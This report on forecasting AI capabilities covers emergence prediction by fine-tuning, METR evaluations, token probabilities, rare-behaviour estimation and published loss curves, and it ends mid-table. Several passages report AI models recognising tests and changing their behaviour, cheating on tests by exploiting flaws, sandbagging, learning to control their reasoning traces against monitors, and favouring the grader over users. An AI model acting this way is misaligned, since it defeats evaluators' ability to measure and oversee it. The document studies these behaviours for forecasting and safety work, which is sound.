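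On some tasks, models score no better than chance until training reaches a certain scale, and then they start to improve. Before that point, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, but they can get information by fine-tuning the models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning makes the skill appear in weaker models, and that the more examples the models see, the earlier it appears.

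The method describes a model's score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's pretraining loss and E is the loss at which the skill appears. B is roughly the score from guessing, and A controls how quickly the score rises. Fine-tuning on D examples moves E according to a second formula,

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The researchers fine-tune many checkpoints on different numbers of examples and fit both formulas jointly to the results. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a future model should show the skill without any fine-tuning.

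Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checked the predictions against the versions with seven and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to find out how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the prediction still held when the skill needed 4.3 times as much compute as the best remaining checkpoint had used. The multiple was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. The mathematics result is less solid because one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

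If a developer quadrupled its training compute every year, these figures would amount to between six and 13 months of warning. That would be useful, but much longer warning is possible once a skill has begun to appear. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on such tasks from models with 1,000 times less compute.

They also tried the method on APPS, a harder programming benchmark. Even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of its problems. The method predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this prediction because they had no larger model in the series.

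It is unclear how well the method would work on today's frontier models. It measures progress by pretraining loss, which omits the effect of reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on one narrow task may do little for agents that must combine many skills. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning uncovers a skill the model already has or speeds up learning it. The distinction may not matter much for a forecast about the next model, because a skill that today's model can learn from a few hundred examples will probably appear soon either way.

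### What reasoning traces added for GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025 relied on two other kinds of access. Over three weeks, METR read the model's reasoning traces from some of the tests, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. METR could not have used an API to answer some of these questions, such as whether OpenAI had evidence that contradicted METR's results.

An automated monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the traces saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the METR task it had been given. For at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved, METR was confident that the failures reflected real limits.

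METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, and that this would probably remain true after some further development. According to OpenAI, the background information gave METR much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits both the traces and the checklist. The time horizon was in line with the existing trend, so the extra access mainly made a large underestimate less likely.

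The answers came from the company under evaluation, and METR stated in its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it had not independently verified them. In the same report, METR extrapolated the growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models and took the 97.5th percentile as a worst case, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute.

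Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the model came from another developer and METR measured it on a newer set of tasks, but a worst case should probably allow for a longer time horizon. Good access to one model can help forecasters confirm that it is on the trend, but they still can't be sure that the trend will continue.

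Reasoning traces can also show that a score is too high. METR's review of GPT-5's traces found many cases in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test. A score is a lower bound on the model's capability only if the tester catches these cases.

By June 2026, cheating had become a major problem for measurement, and a forecaster facing it needs better tests more than deeper access. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the raw reasoning traces and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used the long-term trend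 and other scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Traces are useful only while they reflect what the model is doing. Encouragingly, METR's 2025 experiments found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for a monitor to notice. In April 2026, however, METR fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples to follow instructions about what they wrote in their reasoning. This small amount of training tripled its measure of how well the models could control their traces on unfamiliar tasks, from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low.

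### Do models that recognise tests spoil the forecast?

In November 2026, METR published a study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave, often by offering it a chance to misbehave. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an alignment test looked fake or like a trap.

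This is a problem for alignment tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already said that models typically know when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. The effect on capability forecasts is less direct, because a model that behaves well in alignment tests but performs normally in capability tests would still get accurate capability scores. Cheating also suggests that current models try to inflate their scores more often than they try to lower them.

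But a model that can recognise a capability test could also deliberately underperform on it, and METR warns that capable models may do so. If this sandbagging began with one generation of models, forecasters could mistake it for a slowdown, as they could with a growing release delay. Tests of dangerous skills seem most at risk, since a request to help with a cyberattack looks more like a test than a request to fix a bug does. Fine-tuning on correct examples would be a sensible check for these tests, because in the sandbagging game it restored performance even when the blue team could not tell which models were sandbagging.

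### Is a good team with an API enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need much more than a model's outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend on which ones they think of. Without more access, they also cannot test the model separately from its filters. Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists, but they provide only weak evidence that there are no others.

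Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have white-box access as well as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Some of this material would save auditors time, because the developer already has good fine-tuning settings, which can take weeks or months to find.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it calls the minimum for an informative audit. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. Black-box access carries less risk, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

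For forecasts of coding ability, METR's experience suggests that a skilled team can elicit most of a model's ability through an API. METR's scaffold outperformed OpenAI's own, and OpenAI said it knew of no other technique that would drastically improve the results. This evidence comes from one evaluator and one developer, and METR needed OpenAI's answers to rule out a large gain that it had missed. But answering a list of questions takes a developer much less effort than providing access to the model's internals.

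The argument for white-box access is stronger for audits than for most forecasts. An auditor has to worry about an input that causes a disaster once in a million attempts, but such an input would not visibly change a time horizon. Forecasts of dangerous skills are the main exception, because refusals and sandbagging can hide the ability the forecaster wants to measure.

Forecasters may not need full white-box access even for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box method, but note that a developer can offer it through an API without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. With such an API and a helpful-only model, an outside team could run most of the fine-tuning experiments that recovered hidden skills. Developers would have to tightly control access to the API, because fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training.

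## What do token probabilities and training checkpoints add?

Fine-tuning can reveal a model's hidden skills, but forecasters also want to know about skills the model has only partly learned. Most tests show little of this progress because they mark each answer right or wrong. Token probabilities, which some APIs return with the text, can show how close a model came to the right answer, and comparing them across training checkpoints can show how quickly it is getting closer.

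### Why scores jump

Suppose that a task needs a 50-token answer and every token must be right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then

P(whole answer right) = p^50.

The model's average loss on the correct answer is −ln p.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss on the correct answer | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
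| 80% | 0.223 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 61% |

Going from 80% to 90% cuts the loss by half, yet both models would most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions. Another halving of the loss brings the score to 8%, and soon afterwards the model solves most of the problems. A forecaster who has only the scores sees no improvement for a long time and then a sudden jump. With the probabilities, they could see the loss falling throughout and estimate when the score would start rising.

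### Are sudden capabilities real?

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these sudden gains result from the scoring rule. They gave arithmetic problems to four GPT-3 models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The skill seemed to appear suddenly when only a perfect answer counted, but the same answers showed steady improvement with model size when scored by the number of wrong tokens.

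Using many more test questions also made the leap disappear without changing the scoring rule, and showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the leaps that other researchers had identified appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that better measures do not remove every leap in performance. They tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and scored them by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

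Other critics objected to the statistics. The 2023 paper looked for leaps with a score that divides the total gain by the median step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 8.5, too low to count as emergence, although the last step is plainly a leap.

Experiments on small models also provide evidence of real discontinuity. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, a forecaster can at best give the probability that the next training run will produce a model with a given skill. Outsiders would struggle to check this at the frontier, because few developers would repeat an expensive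 run just to see how much the result varies.

The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, because a sum with three of its four digits right is still wrong and a program that almost works may be useless. A model's usefulness can therefore jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Forecasters need another measurement that lets them anticipate the jump, as one did in the GPT-3 experiments. Du's tipping points are harder to anticipate, because a forecaster must know the critical loss before any model has reached it. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method is one attempt to estimate that loss.

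### Why multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict

Schaeffer's later work explains why probabilities do not solve the whole problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each score through the steps of its calculation:

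1. The model gives the correct option a probability, out of everything it could write next.
2. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
3. The option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, which is either right or wrong.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the results for about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute at the first step. Only 40% did after the second step, and the share was even lower for accuracy. The Brier score did little better than the rescaled probabilities it is calculated from.

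Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a four-option question answers correctly if it spreads the other 60% evenly, but fails if it puts all 60% on one wrong option. As models grow, the probability of the correct option rises fairly predictably, but the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out these fluctuations.

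This may explain part of the disagreement with Du and colleagues, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. It also means that a forecaster needs the probability of every option on the list. An API that reports probabilities only for the tokens the model wrote leaves out most of these. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option for each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

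### Forecasting rare behaviour

Probabilities are especially useful for behaviour too rare to turn up in an ordinary test. If a model produces some output once in a million attempts, a tester needs n attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, where

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n = 0.95.

A tester needs about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an output that the model produces once in a million tries. If the API reports probabilities for any text the tester supplies, the tester can instead enter the exact output and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single pass through the model.

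Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this shortcut to predict what a model would do across far more prompts than they had tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they studied Claude models. For each prompt they calculated an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. They then converted it to a score,

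ψ = −log(−log p).

Statistical theory suggests that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ should fall roughly in a straight line:

log(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extended it to estimate the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. For misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried.

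A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the obvious alternative, fitting a standard bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, did worse. It underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to believe that a model is safe to release.

The shortcut is seriously limited because it measures the probability of only one exact wording. A model can word the same instructions in many ways, and their combined probability may be much higher. To count any useful answer, Jones and colleagues had to sample outputs instead, at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, or about a million in total. The forecasts still worked fairly well.

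A cheaper method combines sampling with probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's activations to create an unsafe version that misbehaves often. They sampled k outputs from the unsafe version, then corrected for having made misbehaviour more common:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(output) / q(output)] × h(output).

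Here p is the output's probability under the original model, q is its probability under the unsafe one, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repeated sampling. It requires token probabilities and control over the model's internals, so few outsiders could use it on a closed model.

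Outsiders can estimate the probability of some rare events without token probabilities or training checkpoints. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this using only the outputs of 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generates similar prompts, and repeats. The estimate multiplies together the shares of prompts that pass each stage, so six stages with a pass rate of one in ten would correspond to one in a million. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often a model rambles at excessive length. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in normal use.

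All these estimates depend on the test prompts resembling the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when a small share ε of prompts is of a kind that behaves differently from the rest. The chance that m test prompts include none of them, while N prompts in use include at least one, is about

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε)).

If one prompt in 100,000 is of this kind, there is about a 99% chance that a test with 1,000 prompts will miss it and a million real prompts will include it. Extrapolating from the test would not help, because the test contains no trace of the problem. Jones and colleagues did not test such a shift either, and people who want to misuse a model will change their prompts until something works.

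Most of this research is about harm, but the same reasoning applies to ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would normally score zero on it, though its successor might solve it routinely. A forecaster can look for such rare successes through the public API by paying for more attempts, as long as software can check the answers, as in programming. Token probabilities give the same information at almost no cost when a correct answer has one short form.

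### What open checkpoint suites show

Researchers mostly study checkpoints using suites of open models released for this purpose. Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints from throughout training. The largest OLMo run in the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues covered three trillion tokens, but OLMo's creators had accidentally lost that model's earliest checkpoints.

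*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic suite of models. It trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes of up to one billion parameters and from three random starting points, and saved more than 30,000 checkpoints. It then measured how well small models predict which collection will produce the best large model.

Ranking the 25 collections by the results of models with 150 million parameters gave the right winner in about 80% of the 300 pairwise comparisons. These small models needed only about 2% of the compute of the large ones. Eight methods that fitted curves through the results of several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

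Probabilities helped most when the models were very small. Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of comparisons on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the compute when they used the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The benchmarks included two programming tests on which small models solve very few problems. An unfinished run was as informative as a completed smaller run that used the same compute, which suggests that checkpoints could be useful for forecasting.

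But forecasters usually need to predict a score, which is harder than choosing the better of two datasets, and the evidence for this is less favourable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with pretraining loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse, or improved suddenly.

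Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used different models and a different number of answer options. On a reading test, the text used to measure loss determined which of two training datasets looked better. A forecaster who receives a loss figure therefore needs to know which text was used to measure it.

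*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a predictable curve when plotted directly against training compute. The two results are compatible because a forecaster can choose benchmarks that scale predictably, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will continue to do so. Averaging many tasks also gives a clearer trend than any single task, which is another argument for indices like Epoch AI's.

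According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. The paper also describes a more reliable pattern, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025. Models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. This pattern is less useful to forecasters because developers have good reason to improve their data from one generation to the next.

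Single checkpoints are noisy as well. In *DataDecide*, rerunning training from a different random starting point could change accuracy by about two percentage points on most tasks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, while a measure based on probabilities was usually smoother. A forecaster who has only the accuracy scores of three checkpoints could easily mistake noise for a trend.

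### What checkpoints of closed models would add

The main benefit of checkpoints would be lead time. If pretraining takes three months, and reinforcement learning, testing and preparation for release take another three, a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through pretraining would exist more than five months before the public could use the model. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, that is about one and a half doublings.

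Dated checkpoints would also let forecasters correct for a growing delay between training and release by plotting ability against each checkpoint's date instead of the model's release date.

An early checkpoint is difficult to test because a base model in the middle of pretraining does not reliably follow instructions or use tools. It would fail most of METR's tasks regardless of what it had learned. The tester would have to fine-tune it or measure the probabilities it assigns to correct answers. The lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose would not be enough for this, because it includes checkpoints but not token probabilities, which can reveal details of a model's design.

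Even then, the forecaster would have to estimate what the rest of training will add. Developers usually make smaller changes to the weights towards the end of a run, which improves the model further, so a checkpoint from the middle of the run understates the final result. Magnusson and colleagues left such checkpoints out when they fitted their curve for loss, because accounting for this effect would have required more data. Reinforcement learning then changes the model again. Checkpoints from that stage would be much closer to the finished product but would give less warning, perhaps two or three months in this example.

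Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, argues that outsiders should not have to wait for the final checkpoint. It says that tests at that point could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, including one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo gives three reasons why late tests are insufficient:

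- A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by corrupting its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.
- Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it.

This argument is about safety, and only its point about timing applies directly to capability forecasts. That point applies strongly because a developer can start to benefit from a model's abilities as soon as its staff can use it. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, since it was working to become an embedded evaluator. In November it announced a pilot at OpenAI that covers models throughout training.

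Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI is better evidence for testing models at several points in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what they expected the grader to reward over what users had asked for. A test of the finished model might detect that preference, but it could not show that it had grown during training or whether it was still growing.

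Full outside tests of every checkpoint would take too long. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested testing during training when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks. This seems a sensible trigger for forecasters too. The developer could run quick benchmarks on every checkpoint and bring in outside testers when the results pass an agreed level. Even after a late test, the model may still change in the last weeks before release, and Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may end up testing something too different from the released version.

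### Do results from open suites apply to frontier models?

The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scores applies to any model and in some ways matters more for agents, which may have to get dozens of steps right in a row. But agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps would probably make the forecast too pessimistic.

The error rates from open suites are much less likely to apply to frontier models. The largest *DataDecide* models have one billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, which is very little by frontier standards. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions, and the models had no reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. An 80% success rate at choosing between datasets for such models is weak evidence of how accurately anyone could predict a frontier model's time horizon.

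Token probabilities are also harder to interpret for models that reason before they answer. Such a model can reach the same answer through an enormous number of reasoning traces, and the probability it assigns to the answer depends on the trace it has just written. One pass through the model therefore doesn't give the overall probability of the answer. The tester has to sample many traces and average the results, which removes much of the efficiency advantage over repeating the test.

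Two results are more encouraging. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on commercial Claude models, so the evidence on rare behaviour does not depend on small open models, though those Claude models are now old. OpenAI also successfully predicted GPT-4's results by relying on a series of its own models trained in similar ways. Outside forecasters lack such a series, though the open suites imitate it.

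A developer could test, with little effort, how well outsiders can forecast a finished model's performance from its early checkpoints. It could give them the checkpoints' scores and answer probabilities on a fixed set of tasks, have them record a forecast, and publish the result after release. A few rounds would produce error rates for forecasts of frontier models, including the effect of reinforcement learning.

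## What can be forecast from a developer's training loss?

Forecasters have had little chance to study checkpoints of frontier models. In November and December 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining loss figures for their base models, covering several years, which forecasters can use without access to the models. The value of these figures for forecasting depends on how regularly loss falls and how closely a model's abilities follow it.

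### How loss falls as training grows

Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct token. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), a model reads "I really like" and gives the next token, "chocolate", a probability of 40%, so that token's loss is 0.92.

Loss is attractive to forecasters because it usually follows a simple formula, known as a scaling law:

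L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because no model can fully predict what somebody will write next. A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and α controls how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. A developer can train several small models, find the values of E, A and α that fit their losses, and predict the loss of a much larger model before training it.

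For example, let E be 0.5, α be 0.15 and the current model's loss be 0.90. Ten times as much compute would reduce the loss to about 0.78, and the next two tenfold increases would reduce it to about 0.70 and 0.64. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the curve of loss over time should gradually flatten, but OpenAI's has recently steepened.

### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards, including common limits on development, and released the figures as a first step.

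The table uses the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss L into the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean, e^(−L)).

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
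| Range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These small differences in loss compound over a long text. A typical 50-token stretch of the test code is e^(50 × 0.15) ≈ 1,800 times more probable under a model with a loss of 0.76 than under GPT-4.

The losses fell unevenly. GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's, and GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 from April 2026. The big drop came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz points out a further gap between GPT-6.2 and a model that OpenAI has not released.

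Two days after OpenAI's release, Cotra and Denain published METR's analysis. They fitted two joined straight lines to the losses and left out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll, METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted.

The slower rate, 0.022 a year, averages two very different periods. It adds up to a fall of about 0.07 over a little more than three years, but loss had already fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Apart from GPT-4.5, loss was nearly flat for the rest of the period.

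### When would loss reach 0.70?

Loss has to fall by another 0.06 to 0.08 to get from 0.76 to the range that OpenAI calls transformative. This would take about five to six months at the new rate of 0.156 a year, compared with about three years at the old rate.

A third possibility is the average over the whole period. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from about November 2026, loss has fallen by 0.23 in the four years since GPT-3.5, or about 0.058 a year.

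| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 to 0.68 | Loss in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 to 6 months | 0.60 |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | 0.058 | 12 to 17 months | 0.70 |
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 to 3.6 years | 0.74 |

Counting from November 2026, the fast forecast gives April or May 2027, and the slow one gives mid-2029 to mid-2030. METR's wider range of four to ten times the old rate widens the fast forecast to 3 to 11 months. The starting date is also uncertain, because a developer can measure a base model's loss months before releasing the finished product. OpenAI said that another "avalanche" of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which fits the fast or middle forecast.

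All three forecasts assume that loss falls in a straight line, but the scaling law implies that each further reduction of the same size will take more compute than the last. How much more depends on the floor, and nobody outside OpenAI knows where it is. With α at 0.15, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about three times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, but about 46 times as much if the floor is 0.6. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's article lists the unknown floor as one of four problems with the metric.

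A forecaster who got the date right would still not know what the new model could do, because loss is not tied to tests of particular abilities, which is another of the four problems. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is OpenAI's judgement rather than the result of a formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could link a loss of 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics only after the mathematics had appeared. Fine-tuning experiments like those of Snell and colleagues could estimate the critical loss for a skill in advance, but they need a series of checkpoints as well as the loss figures.

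### Did pretraining really speed up?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result, and there is a good statistical reason to agree. Every model predicted the same text, so an unusually hard or easy passage would affect them all similarly. A small test set could easily make one model's measured loss slightly too high or too low, but is less likely to produce a steep fall across several models in a row.

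Recent models may also have trained on more code, in which case they might predict OpenAI's codebase much better without having improved as much at anything else. The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three measures agreed closely, and the main result hardly depended on which one was used. If OpenAI's models behave the same way, measuring loss on code is not a serious problem, but nobody can check this until OpenAI publishes losses on other kinds of text.

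The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may also have affected the figures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older version than GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. Because loss is an average per token, a tokenizer that makes fewer, longer tokens can raise it even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, if the negative logarithms for a page of code add up to 225, the loss is 0.90 when the page is cut into 250 tokens and 1.00 when it is cut into 225.

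An uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4, making the flat period look flatter than it was and exaggerating the contrast with 2026. But it could not have caused a fall that began almost two years after GPT-4o, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

The most convincing alternative explanation is that the fall is real but has an ordinary cause. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2's pretraining came five or six months later. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had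 time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and use computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

The scaling law gives some support to this view. If better methods count as extra compute, the speed at which loss falls is

rate = α × g × (L − E),

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of this "effective" compute. The values of α, L and E should be about the same just before February 2026 and just after, so a rate 7.1 times as high means that g is 7.1 times as high too. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow about 137-fold a year (2^7.1), which no developer could keep up for long. If it had been growing by only 20% a year, the new pace would be about 3.6-fold, which is much easier to believe.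 On this reading, OpenAI's acceleration looks extraordinary mainly because its earlier progress was so slow. The calculation would not hold if OpenAI had found much better training data, because that could change α or E as well.

The similar losses of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 support the same conclusion. By April 2026, OpenAI had only returned to the loss it had reached 14 months earlier with a larger model, GPT-4.5. But GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss by November, and the unreleased model's was lower still, so catching up with GPT-4.5 cannot fully explain the improvement.

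If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly, perhaps at about the four-year average. If AI tools or new methods have permanently accelerated its research, the fast rate could last longer. The two cases should be easy to tell apart by late 2027, because the forecasts for that November range from 0.60 to 0.74. For now, the middle forecast seems the most sensible starting point, and there is a substantial chance that the loss will reach 0.68 to 0.70 within half a year.

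More data could help distinguish between the explanations sooner. Cotra hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI's example, and Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That plot would show whether OpenAI had simply trained bigger models or was getting more from each unit of compute. The dates when pretraining ended would also help, because release dates depend on product decisions as well as the pace of research.

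### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool. METR added the curve to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR suggests part of the difference may be because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling. This roughly fits gw's explanation, since a company that never fell behind has less catching up to do. Still, if OpenAI's delays were the only cause, it would be a strange coincidence that progress sped up somewhat at both companies.

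A forecaster can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because the companies used different test texts. Code is usually easier to predict than prose because the rules of the programming language determine much of it, and a company's own code may repeat the same patterns. A model with a loss of 0.8 on one text could therefore be weaker than a model with a loss of 1.5 on another. If the tokenizers differ, the losses are also averaged over different units.

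The order of the models can also change with the text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the *Paloma* benchmark from many kinds of writing because they did not want to assume that loss on one kind carries over to the others. Ivanov found that losses on individual datasets did not always agree as well as those on his three broad mixtures. Averaging loss over several varied texts is therefore safer than using a single codebase.

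Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make the companies' figures comparable by building a shared dataset for testing all the frontier developers. The developers would run the test themselves and report a single number, the loss per character, so they would not have to hand over their models. The third party would have to keep the text private and replace it regularly, or it could end up in the training data.

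### Capability gains at constant loss

Even a perfectly comparable loss figure would miss everything that happens after pretraining. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) produced large gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with almost no change in loss. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its loss either, because loss is measured on the base model's immediate next-token predictions.

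GPT-4o and o3 are the standard example, and OpenAI's loss figures allow two more comparisons. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores, which differ slightly from the ones Lorica gave (127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3).

| Models with similar loss | ECI scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|
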